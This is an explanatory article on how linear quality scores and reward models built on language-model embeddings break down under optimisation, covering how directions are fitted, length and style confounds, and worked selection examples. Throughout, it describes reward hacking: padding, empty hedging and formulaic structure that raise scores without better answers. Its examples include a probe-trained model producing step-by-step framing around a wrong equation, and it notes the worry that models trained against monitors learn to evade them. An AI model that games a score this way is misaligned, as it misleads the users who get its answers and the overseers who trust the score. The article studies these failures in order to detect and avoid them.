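# Goodhart's law when a quality score in embedding space is used as an optimisation target

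## What an embedding-space quality score is and what it means to optimise it

An embedding-space quality score is a number that estimates how good a language model's answer is, computed from the vector that a neural network produces from the answer. Developers can use the score to compare answers, choose which one a user sees, or train a model. Goodhart's law is an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A quality score can stop being a good measure of quality in this way as soon as anyone tries to raise it.

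### From an answer to a number

Two possible answers to the question "At what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres?" are "About 90 °C, because the air pressure is lower up there" and "100 °C, because water always boils at 100 °C." A reader who knows some physics prefers the first, but a program needs another way to tell them apart.

The program passes the question and one answer together through an encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers. That list is the embedding. When the encoder is itself a language model, the embedding is usually a hidden state: the internal values of one layer at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). It typically has a few thousand entries. The program then computes

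score = w · e(x, y) + b

Here x is the question, y is the answer, and e(x, y) is the embedding of the two together. The vector w is the quality direction, fitted beforehand to answers with known labels so that better answers lie further along it. The dot product multiplies each entry of w by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the results. The constant b shifts every score by the same amount, so it never changes which of two answers scores higher.

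In an invented example with three-entry embeddings, let w be (0.8, 0, 0.6) and b be 0.1. If the 90 °C answer has the embedding (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), its score is 0.40 + 0 + 0.06 + 0.1 = 0.56. If the 100 °C answer has the embedding (0.1, 0.3, 0.1), its score is 0.08 + 0 + 0.06 + 0.1 = 0.24. The correct answer, 90 °C, scores higher only because its embedding lies further along w; the program has not checked any physics.

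Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, built a score of this kind for multiple-choice questions. They took hidden states from about two thirds of the way through a language model, without changing its weights, and scaled each to length one. They then averaged the differences between the hidden states for right and wrong answers across fifty labelled examples to get the direction. Scoring a candidate took one pass through the model and one dot product. With Gemma-2-2B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the highest-scoring candidate was correct 66.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability.

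The direction provides a real but far from perfect signal. When Armstrong and colleagues used it to judge single question-and-answer pairs, it reached an AUROC of 0.693, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Their candidates were short options with one right choice. In most uses, true quality, meaning whatever the score ought to track, includes more than correctness, because an answer should also be useful to the person who asked.

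### Why a team would want one

The usual alternative is a judge model, a large language model instructed to grade answers. Each grade requires a full run of that model and can vary from run to run. A frozen encoder and a fixed w give the same text the same score every time, apart from numerical noise.

Using stored embeddings can greatly reduce the time needed to train and run a scorer. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, compared scorers that take stored embeddings as input with scorers that are language models themselves. Training on 10,000 examples and evaluating on 4,000 took 8 seconds on a CPU for one embedding-based scorer, against 4,755 seconds on a GPU for a scorer built on Gemma-2B. They also considered a typical evaluation in which a scorer picks the best of 500 answers to each prompt. This needed six million passes through a language model, which took over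 100 hours of GPU time. With the embeddings already on disk, it took about a minute. The embedding-based scorers kept up with the Gemma-2B scorer on harmlessness data but fell behind it on helpfulness data. They were decision trees and small neural networks rather than a single direction, so these results don't show how well a purely linear score would do.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to correct its own false claims, using rewards from probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal vectors. Most probes are linear, but theirs used a slightly richer design with attention. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,818. They estimated that the judge they would otherwise have used, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, would have cost $344,064.

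Prasad and colleagues still relied on a judge, using Gemini to label the examples on which they trained the probes. A quality score needs no judge when it runs, but its direction is learned from labels supplied by a person or model, and it can inherit the labeller's mistakes. Running the score takes very little compute, which also creates a risk because it makes it practical for a team to maximise the score over millions of answers.

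### The same last step in a reward model

Few experiments optimise a quality direction directly. Many more concern reward models, which calculate the final score in the same way.

A reward model is a network trained to score answers, using pairs in which people or another model preferred one answer to the other. It is a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the language model against the reward. Lambert warns that the last step is prone to over-optimisation because the reward is "at best a proxy objective". Over-optimisation means raising a score past the point where true quality stops rising or starts to fall.

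Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, writes the reward as

r = w_r · h_final + b_r

where h_final is the last hidden state at the final token. Rename the symbols and this is the quality score. The vector w_r, known as the reward head, plays the part of the quality direction, and h_final is the embedding. So if a reward head gives positive weight to something that merely accompanies good answers, such as length, a quality direction can go wrong in the same way.

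Not every reward model fits the formula. Nadaf points to ArmoRM, which scores 19 separate objectives and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt, so it has no single reward direction. In all of these models, a deep nonlinear network turns the text into h_final and only the last step is linear, so the formula does not make the network easy to understand.

A more important limit to the likeness is how the encoder is trained. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes the common recipe of starting from a fine-tuned language model, attaching a new linear head with random weights, and training on preferences. *CRISP* (2026), a project on culturally appropriate answers, uses the same head and states that training updates the whole network along with it. The embedding therefore changes during training to fit the preference data. A quality direction may instead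 use a frozen encoder, as in Armstrong and colleagues' work, where only w is fitted to the labels.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) compared a head on a frozen encoder with a head trained together with its encoder. With 8,000 training examples, the frozen encoder ranked 62.2% of pairs correctly on data like its training data, and the trained one 66.1%. On HHH Alignment, a test set unlike the training data, the frozen encoder did better, at 68.8% against 65.1%. On MT Bench, another unfamiliar set, they were level. The paper also reports that the fully trained model can do better when there is enough data. Freezing the encoder therefore does not guarantee a better or worse score, but it may lead to different errors from those of a reward model whose embedding changed during training. Evidence from reward models is most useful here when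 the fault lies in the labels or the head, and needs more caution when the fault may come from retraining the encoder.

### Measuring with the score and optimising it

A team measures with the score when it scores a set of answers without changing them. It optimises the score when it uses the results to choose which answers a user receives or to change how the model writes in future. The policy is the model whose answers the team is optimising.

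A scorer that ranks most ordinary pairs correctly may still choose badly when used to pick the best answer from many. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which fits a linear head to a frozen encoder of images and text, found that higher accuracy on preference pairs does not always lead to better selection. It recommends that anyone choosing a reward model test it on samples from their own policy.

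Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes three ways to optimise.

**Best-of-N selection** samples N answers to a prompt from an unchanged policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. Users see only answers that the policy could already have written, but a large N makes rare answers with oddly high scores more likely to appear.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy generates answers, the scorer grades them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Over many rounds, behaviour that was rare can become the norm on every prompt.

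**Prompt revision** changes the standing instructions. A person or an automatic search edits the prompt, scores the resulting answers, and keeps the edit if the score went up. The weights stay fixed, but the new instruction affects every later answer. In a production case that Wahi reports, a prompt change raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had led the model to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The scorer was a judge model, but the prompt search needed only a number, which an embedding score also provides.

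Researchers often describe how hard a system has optimised by its KL divergence from the original policy. Each answer the optimised policy writes has a probability under that policy and a probability under the original. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the optimised policy concentrates on answers that the original seldom gave. For best-of-N selection, Wahi cites an upper limit of log N − (N − 1)/N. With natural logarithms this is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.2 for N = 500, so even a very large pool moves the distribution only moderately.

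In reinforcement learning, the objective usually includes a penalty on the divergence. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes training as maximising the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started.

The divergence between the optimised policy and the original doesn't measure how much harm the optimisation has done. Suppose the original policy opens one answer in ten with "Let's go through this step by step", and the optimised policy keeps only answers of that sort. The divergence is the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3, whether or not the habit helps anyone. A policy can therefore come to rely on a shortcut it already takes now and then without diverging much. Wahi makes the general point that a small move can concentrate probability on a flaw close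 to the starting policy, while a larger one may go where the score is accurate.

### Fixed and shared encoders

Optimisation also depends on whose network computes the embedding.

With a fixed encoder, the policy can influence the score only through the text it writes. The encoder can be a different model, as when Sun and colleagues used Gemma-2B to embed answers by Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B, or a frozen copy of the policy from before training. Prasad and colleagues chose the frozen copy and ran their reward probes on the base model's internal vectors, never on those of the model in training, because of a common worry that a model trained against a monitor will learn to evade it. They judged that this precaution worked in their experiment, alongside checks that kept the text natural, but acknowledged that more optimisation might change the result. A frozen encoder blocks one route to a falsely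 high score, but the policy can still find text that the encoder places too far along w.

A shared encoder uses the policy's own weights. The policy already computes hidden states as it writes, so the embedding needs no separate encoding step. But updating the policy also updates the encoder, so the same text can have a different embedding, and therefore a different score, after training. A direction fitted to the old embeddings may no longer measure quality as it did before.

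In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested something close to this with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on arithmetic puzzles. They rewarded the model with the score from a linear probe for correctness, which they read on a copy of the model reloaded each round from the latest weights. Before training, adding the probe direction to the hidden state changed the model's accuracy no more than adding a random direction did. After training, adding the probe direction gave accuracy 8.3 percentage points higher than adding a random direction, at one of the three strengths they tried. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test used about a hundred puzzles. The score also entered the training update as a plain number, so nothing pushed the internal vectors along w directly, and any change in them was probably a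 by-product of the model learning to write differently.

### Goodhart's law and three shortcuts

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, in which the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. For a quality score, the regularity is that answers further along w tend to be better, and optimising the score applies the pressure.

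Goodhart's law has exceptions. Wahi notes that a score differing from true quality only by a constant would rank every answer correctly, so selecting by it could do no harm. The harm depends on whether the score's errors favour answers that the optimiser can reach.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy, or the procedure that selects its answers, gains score through errors in the score instead of through better work. Wang and colleagues reserve the term for cases where true quality falls as the score rises. Wahi also includes cases where true quality stays the same. The broader sense is more useful here because a team that raises the score without improving its answers has still been misled. A shortcut is any change to an answer that raises the score without raising true quality. Three kinds of shortcut recur in language models.

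Padding is added text that the reader doesn't need. If the third entry of the invented embedding in the boiling-water example grows with length, adding four paragraphs on the water cycle to the wrong answer might change its embedding to (0.1, 0.3, 0.9). Its score would then be 0.72, higher than the short correct answer's 0.56.

Hedging means adding qualifications or alternative answers. "About 90 °C, give or take a degree with the weather" reports a real uncertainty and is good practice. "Perhaps 90 °C, though some sources might suggest 95 or even 100 °C, depending on various factors" covers several answers and leaves the reader unsure which to use. Only the second is a shortcut, and a score may not distinguish the two if the labelled answers rarely showed the difference.

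Formulaic structure means stock phrases or layouts that appear regardless of content. Headings and numbered steps can help. Lambert, for example, compares a one-sentence reply about sleeping better with a long one full of lists and bold type, and calls the long one richer. But structure becomes a problem when it comes without substance. In one of Yeung and Ramaswamy's puzzles, the model had to write an equation that uses 97, 11 and 46 once each and equals 62. After training on the probe's score, the model opened with "Let me analyze this step by step", began a numbered list, and offered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137.

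## Fitting the quality direction and finding out what else it has learned

Several formulas can turn labelled answers into the quality direction w. The labels may be numerical ratings, pass or fail results, or preferences between two answers. Good answers usually share other traits, such as length, and the usual formulas differ in how they treat these traits, so two teams with the same data can end up with different directions.

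### Four ways to fit w

The simplest formula is the difference of means, the kind that Armstrong and colleagues used:

w = mean(e | good) − mean(e | bad)

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) used this formula to separate passing from failing problem attempts by diffusion language models, which write a passage by refining all of it over several steps. In its later experiments, it subtracted each problem's average embedding from every attempt at that problem before fitting. Easy problems supply more of the passing attempts, so without this step w could partly measure how easy the problem was. The formula does not set the constant b. A team that needs a cut-off between good and bad can place it halfway between the two projected averages, as *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) did with medical questions and answers.

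Principal component analysis (PCA) works on pairs. For each pair i the team computes a difference,

Δ_i = e(x_i, good answer) − e(x_i, bad answer)

and PCA finds the unit vector v for which v · Δ_i has the largest variance. The result is an axis without a sign, so the team still needs a few labels to learn which end is the good one. The axis follows whatever varies most between the paired answers, and that may be topic or length. There is also a trap in the arithmetic. PCA normally subtracts the average difference first, and if every difference runs from bad to good, this removes the very shift the team is looking for. Taking about half of the differences in the opposite order brings the average close to zero and avoids the problem.

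Regression makes fuller use of the labels. For good and bad answers, logistic regression chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ [t log σ(w · e + b) + (1 − t) log(1 − σ(w · e + b))] + λ‖w‖²

where t is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For numerical ratings s, ridge regression minimises

Σ (s − w · e − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The last term in each formula penalises large weights. This penalty matters because an embedding has thousands of entries and a team may have only a few hundred labels. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted logistic regressions to the internal vectors of an image classifier, using fifty positive and fifty negative images for each of 148 concepts. Every regression separated its training images perfectly. With such perfect separation and no penalty, the weights can grow without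 limit, and the direction can depend on the optimisation algorithm.

The last method trains a head on preferences. Lambert sets out the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden strength r and puts the chance that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at σ(r₁ − r₂). Training minimises

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

With a linear head, the difference in strengths is w · Δ, so this is logistic regression on pair differences with no constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also reduces the problem to classification for reward models that take embeddings as input. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the loss depends only on differences, so the zero point of the scale has no meaning and a positive score does not mean that an answer is good.

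*OR Else* also shows how weak such a head can be. It trained a small nonlinear head on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B with 8,000 preference pairs, then used it as the reward in all its policy training. The head ranked only 60–61% of those same pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, got better results with much less data. They found directions in a frozen model's hidden states that were active more often in either preferred or rejected answers, then trained a small head on 256 projections onto these directions. With 1,000 labelled samples and Gemma-2-9B, this head was more accurate on truthfulness data than reward models they had built by fine-tuning a language model. The two studies used different encoders, tasks and heads, so comparing them does not show why *SparseRM* did better.

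### How closely fitted scores agree with people

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), an early demonstration from the AI safety research organisation FAR AI, used pairs of everyday scenarios that people had ranked by pleasantness. In one pair, the bristles of a new toothbrush feel soft in one scenario and hurt the person's gums in the other. PCA on the differences between paired embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 gave a single direction that identified the more pleasant scenario 73.7% of the time. BERT-large, an older language model, reached 74.6% after fine-tuning on the whole training set. PCA on single scenarios instead of differences reached 68.4% at best. The two toothbrush scenarios share their first sentence, so subtracting one embedding from the other removes much that has nothing to do with pleasantness, but two long answers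 to a question rarely match so closely.

*RepEval* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to text quality. It puts a text inside a prompt such as "Is the following sentence fluent?" and takes a hidden state from near the end of the prompt in Mistral-7B. It then runs PCA on the differences between the hidden states of good and bad texts, adds up the leading components weighted by importance, and projects new texts onto the sum. Fitting used only 5 or 20 pairs, drawn from datasets on text simplification and coherence. The tests used other datasets, covering summaries, dialogue and descriptions of structured data.

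With 20 pairs, the score's Spearman correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.33 to 0.59 over thirteen combinations of dataset and criterion. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical. In eleven of the thirteen combinations, the score agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did. That is a good result for so few labels, although a correlation of 0.33 leaves much disagreement. Sheng and colleagues also tried 2,000 random directions in place of the fitted one, and almost none did better.

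A separate version chooses between two answers by placing both in one prompt, in both orders, and comparing the projections. With 20 training pairs, it chose the human-preferred answer 97.7% of the time on HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, 80.4% on MT Bench, and 75.0% on Auto-J, where GPT-4 reached 83.1%. This version is harder to use as an optimisation target because it compares two answers instead of scoring each one separately.

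*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and Wu, 2026) measures users' satisfaction with a chatbot. It gives Qwen3-14B a conversation and a scoring guide, followed by either a top or a bottom score. The embedding is the hidden state for the top score minus the one for the bottom score, which should remove much of what the two prompts share. It fits w with partial least squares, a form of regression that looks for directions with high covariance with the ratings. It also uses two other inputs, the length of the difference vector and its distance from the average, so the whole score is not strictly linear in the embedding.

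For the main test, senior experts rated 700 conversations from a working product. BoRP reached a Pearson correlation of 0.806 with the experts and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.796. Alpha measures agreement between raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Sun, Zhang and Wu also prompted the much larger Qwen3-Max to give scores, and it reached an alpha of 0.733. When they replaced partial least squares with PCA in BoRP, alpha fell to 0.552. They attribute the drop to topic, which can vary more than satisfaction. Training on the natural mix of ratings, without extra weight on the rare extremes, also lowered alpha, to 0.615.

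They then fitted the same design to HelpSteer2, a public dataset with ratings for verbosity, and reached an alpha of 0.695. This shows that a linear fit can detect verbosity in hidden states. The result doesn't measure how much verbosity contributes to a satisfaction score, because the scoring guide in that test was about verbosity.

### When good answers are also longer

Confounding occurs when a property people don't want to reward correlates with quality in the training data. If the good answers are also longer, the difference between the averages reflects length as well as quality. The same applies to headings, numbered steps and confident wording.

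Length and quality can overlap almost completely in a dataset. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs constructed to differ in quality. Choosing the longer output picked the better one in 99.3% of comparisons, while human judges picked it in 66.9%. A direction that measured only length would have looked close to perfect on those pairs. Other datasets are much less skewed. In the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen answers were only slightly longer, and length alone could not separate them from rejected ones.

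An invented example shows how the fitting method matters. Suppose an embedding has two entries, correctness and length, each scaled to have a standard deviation of one within the good answers and within the bad answers. On average, good answers score 0.9 higher than bad ones in correctness and 0.6 higher in length. Within each group, the two entries have a correlation of 0.5, so more correct answers also tend to be longer.

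Difference of means uses the two gaps as the weights, 0.9 for correctness and 0.6 for length. One more unit of correctness raises the score by 0.9, the same amount as 1.5 more units of length.

Regression allows for the correlation. It multiplies the gaps by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the groups, which for two features comes to

correctness: (0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.8

length: (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.2

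In the second line, only 0.15 of the gap in length counts as evidence, because the gap of 0.9 in correctness would by itself predict the other 0.45. One unit of correctness now counts as much as 4 units of length. Least-squares regression on the good and bad labels gives exactly these proportions, and so does logistic regression if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance.

The ridge regression penalty moves the result back towards the difference of means. It adds λ to each variance in the covariance matrix, so the correlation between the features has less effect.

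| Method | Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Units of length worth one unit of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Ridge regression with λ = 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Regression without a penalty | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |

A team with few labels needs a strong penalty to avoid fitting noise, but a strong penalty also leaves more of the length signal in the fitted direction. More labels help because they allow a weaker penalty.

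Even the unpenalised regression keeps some weight on length, which is correct if the only aim is to predict the labels. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a linear probe can use an unwanted feature even when the intended features alone are enough to classify every training example correctly. If the unwanted feature also separates good from bad among the examples closest to the probe's dividing line, tilting the probe towards that feature moves them further from the line. Training that maximises this distance, called the margin, therefore produces the tilted probe. Unpenalised logistic regression approaches the same solution under mild conditions.

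High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a direction measures what its name suggests. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed this with their image classifier. They fitted a probe for a concept such as "horse", collected images without a horse that the probe wrongly accepted, and fitted a second probe with those images as the positive examples and no horses in the training set. Across the 148 concepts, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy in classifying images of the real concept, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions averaged 0.62, where 1 means identical. Much of what the ordinary probes used was probably scenery and other things that accompany the concept.

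No fitting method can separate the effects of two features that always vary together in the data. Suppose correctness and length had the same value in every training answer. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) would then give identical scores to every training answer, and to held-out answers from the same source. They would give very different scores to a long wrong answer, but the data contain none. Ridge regression would give (0.5, 0.5) because those weights have the smallest sum of squares, regardless of what readers value. Adding a few long wrong answers and short correct ones would help separate the features, but even ten times as many answers of the original kind would not.

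### What to read from the encoder and what to train on

A team has to decide which layer to read. Armstrong and colleagues chose one about two thirds of the way through the network. Sheng and colleagues found that agreement with people rose sharply in the middle layers, and they recommend the second half. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on small models to reproduce a larger model's ratings of mathematical and scientific reasoning, and found the strongest signal in the middle to upper layers. This is probably because early layers have not yet combined the words into a meaning, while the last ones specialise in predicting the next token. BoRP is an exception and reads the final layer.

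Studies agree less about which token's embedding to use. Reward models and SparseRM use the last token, whose embedding can draw on the whole answer. Sheng and colleagues often did better with the second or third token from the end. Li and colleagues compared several options on one task and did best by averaging over all tokens and fitting a logistic regression. Each option may be exploitable in a different way. As padding grows, it makes up a larger share of an average, while a last-token embedding may depend heavily on how the answer ends. Each option is therefore worth testing, and none of these studies compared them under optimisation.

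The wording around the answer also changes the embedding. When Sheng and colleagues left out the question about fluency, the correlation between RepEval's fluency score and human ratings fell from 0.377 to 0.021 on one dataset but rose from 0.329 to 0.402 on another. Trying many combinations takes little compute once the hidden states are stored, but the best of many results will look better than it is. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* acknowledges this problem in its own figures, because it chose the best layer using the same scores it reports. A team should choose the layer, token and prompt on one set of questions and report accuracy on another, keeping all answers to a question in the same set.

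The choice of training answers matters more for confounding. If the answers in each pair are equally long, giving weight to length does little to improve a linear fit. A team can select such pairs from existing data or produce them, as *JudgmentBench* did by asking the same model to write a new output within 2% of a requested word count. The paper warns that this can change more than length, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis and a rewrite to a set length may be worse. Matching lengths also hides cases in which a reader needs the longer answer. It is safer to mix pairs of equal length with pairs in which the better answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter.

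A language model could also rewrite both answers in the same neutral prose before they are embedded. This removes layout and stock phrases that would otherwise separate good from bad. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested a similar treatment on judge models, which tend to favour their own answers. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in one humorous style, the paper's measure of this self-preference fell from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 2.0% to 1.2% for the 72B version. The paper suggests that some of the remaining bias may come from the content. When fitting a quality direction, there is also a risk that the rewriter corrects an error or drops a needed qualification, so someone should compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals. If the team trains only on rewritten answers but scores ordinary ones, it applies the direction to styles missing from the training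 data. To avoid this, the team should either rewrite answers before scoring too or train on both the original and rewritten versions.

The training answers should also come from several models, with good and bad answers from each. If one strong model wrote most of the good answers and a weak one wrote most of the bad, w can come to measure which model wrote the text. Li and colleagues avoided this by taking all their answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model mediocre enough to produce both good and bad ones. Their probes separated high from low quality with an F1 score of 80–90%. But because the answers came from a single model, it is unknown how well the probes work on text from other models. All the labels also came from one judge, DeepSeek-V3, which they list as a possible source of bias. The labellers should vary too, because a preference they all share will enter w however well the answers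 are balanced.

### Checking the fitted direction

The easiest check is to correlate the score with word count and with the number of headings, list items and stock phrases in held-out answers. We should expect some correlation across all answers if longer answers really are better, but a correlation among equally good answers to the same question is more worrying.

Pooling different groups of answers can wrongly suggest that a score tracks length. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) studied a score read from selected attention heads in a language model, using answers labelled fair or unfair. The paper had predicted that the heads tracked length, and the score's correlation with length across all the answers was −0.758. But the groups had different prompts, and their average lengths differed by a factor of about 38. Length and the label also overlapped so closely in the original data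 that no analysis could tell which of them the heads followed. A new experiment that varied the conditions gave evidence against length.

It also helps to test how well length alone separates good text from bad. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) fitted a difference-of-means probe to separate plausible descriptions of research methods from specious ones, and the specious ones were shorter. A probe that used only length reached an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.81. The paper then removed from the embeddings the direction that best predicted length and fitted the probe again. On subjects outside its training data, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so length explained only part of the probe's success.

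Style needs a similar baseline. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) trained classifiers on style features alone and found that they could not reliably tell its preferred answers from the others. It also had a language model paraphrase every answer, and the reward models' preferences stayed largely the same. This check can miss padding, because a paraphrase of a long answer is usually long. To separate the effect of a style feature from that of length, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) fits a logistic regression that predicts which answer a judge prefers from both the feature and the difference in word count. A team can use the same regression to predict which answer scores higher.

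The most informative check uses pairs in which style and correctness favour different answers. In the two-feature example, suppose one answer is ahead by one unit of correctness and the other by two units of length. Under difference of means, the correctness lead is worth 0.9 and the length lead 1.2, so the method picks the wrong answer. Under regression without a penalty, the leads are worth 0.8 and 0.4, so it picks the right one. When the better answer is also longer, both methods choose correctly, so those pairs don't show the difference between them.

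*RM-Bench* (2024) tests reward models in this way on chat, code, mathematics and safety. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the design, in which each answer has three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In the Easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the Hard pairs the incorrect answer does. In 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, then one of the best reward models, averaged 70.1% accuracy over all pairs but only 46.6% on the Hard ones, slightly worse than guessing. Those reward models had far more training than a direction fitted to a few hundred labels, so a team has no reason to assume that its own score is free of the problem.

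*BiasReducer* (2026) adds two sources of test pairs. JudgeBiasBench covers seven superficial qualities, including length, assertiveness and appeals to authority. Arena-StyleConflict takes pairs from Arena-140K, a collection of human votes, in which the voter preferred the answer with the plainer style. These pairs are closer to what users see, though a vote for the plainer answer doesn't prove that it was correct.

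A team should measure accuracy on its own questions, report it separately for Easy and Hard pairs, and use the Hard figure to choose between layers or fitting methods. If Hard accuracy is low, the most direct remedy is to add Hard pairs to the training data, because the first fit lacked them. The team then needs fresh pairs, on other questions, to test whether the new direction is better.

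## Why a score that ranks answers well can fail when it is maximised

A team usually measures a score's accuracy on answers that people or models have already written. An optimiser searches for the answers with the highest scores, which may be rare in that sample or missing from it. The accuracy figure averages over ordinary answers, so errors on the answers the optimiser will choose barely affect it.

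Suppose a policy gives a long, confident, wrong answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the score ranks this answer above all the others. A test set of 500 answers has a 61% chance of not containing it. Best-of-N selection returns it whenever it is among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N, or 1.6% for N = 16 and 39% for N = 500. Reinforcement learning can raise the rate further.

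*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. Out of 1,000 candidate solutions, the reward model's top choice was set out in numbered steps but halved David's figure instead of Sarah's. On another question, the model ranked a short, correct solution 976th.

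### A worked model of selection

A small invented model makes the effect exact. Each answer has a quality q and a shortcut strength b, which could be the amount of stock structure it contains. (This b is not the constant in the score formula.) Both are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score S and the true value V are

S = 0.8q + 0.6b

V = q − 0.5b²

At b = 0 the answer has the right amount of structure. A little too much or too little makes the answer barely worse for the reader, but a large excess makes it much worse. The score still rises as b increases.

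On ordinary answers, the score S correlates fairly well with V. S also has a standard deviation of 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its covariance with V is 0.8, all of it from q. The b² term adds nothing to the covariance because b is distributed symmetrically around zero, so the contributions from its positive and negative values cancel. The variance of V is 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, so the correlation is 0.8/√1.5, or about 0.65.

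Now consider only the answers with a particular score s. Among them q averages 0.8s and b averages 0.6s, while b keeps a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The average of b² is its variance plus the square of its mean, or 0.64 + 0.36s². The average true value is therefore

E[V | S = s] = 0.8s − 0.5(0.64 + 0.36s²) = 0.8s − 0.32 − 0.18s²

| Score s | Share of ordinary answers scoring at least s | Average true value at s |
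|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | −0.32 |
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 0.30 |
| 2.2 | 1 in 72 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | −0.82 |

Without any selection, the average true value is −0.5. Selecting for a higher score raises this average until about s = 2.2 and then lowers it. At s = 5, the answers are worse on average than answers picked at random. Their quality q is high, averaging 4, but b averages 3, and the shortcut lowers the true value by an average of 4.82.

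A test set of 1,000 ordinary answers would contain about 14 beyond the peak and probably none above 4, so the team would see quality rise with the score but would see almost none of the later decline.

### When more selection does no harm

The fall comes from the square in V. If the shortcut does harm in proportion to its strength, so that V = q − kb, the average true value becomes

E[V | S = s] = (0.8 − 0.6k)s

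The true value changes linearly with the score. With k = 0.5, each extra unit of score adds 0.5 to the true value, however high the score already is. With k = 4/3, raising the score doesn't change the true value, and with k = 2, selecting for a higher score lowers the true value from the start.

In the straight-line case, the covariance between S and V is also 0.8 − 0.6k, so the test set shows whether higher scores will go with better answers at the extremes. But a test set may not show which case applies. A straight line fitted to ordinary answers has a slope of 0.8 both in the model with the square and in the one with k = 0, where the shortcut does no harm. The two models differ by 4.82 in average true value at s = 5, where the team has no data.

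A rise followed by a fall is therefore one of several possible patterns. Wahi reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) that found four as selection gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

### Directions that the training answers did not cover

The worked model assumes that the score gives the shortcut a positive weight. Yu and colleagues analyse a linear model in which such a weight can sit in the score without affecting its accuracy on familiar answers. They treat an answer as its embedding y and write the true reward as θ\* · y and the learned one as θ̂ · y. The two agree on a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the whole embedding, which stands for the answers that the training data cover. The true reward depends only on that subspace. We can then write

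θ̂ = θ\* + u

where u is at right angles to the subspace. The error on any answer is u · y. For an answer inside the subspace this is exactly zero, however large u is.

In the boiling-water example from the first section, the quality direction was (0.8, 0, 0.6), and the third entry of the embedding grew with length. If that entry had been zero in every training answer, the labels would have provided no evidence for the weight of 0.6, and a weight of 0 or even −6 would have passed the same tests. The weight would first affect the score on an answer with four added paragraphs.

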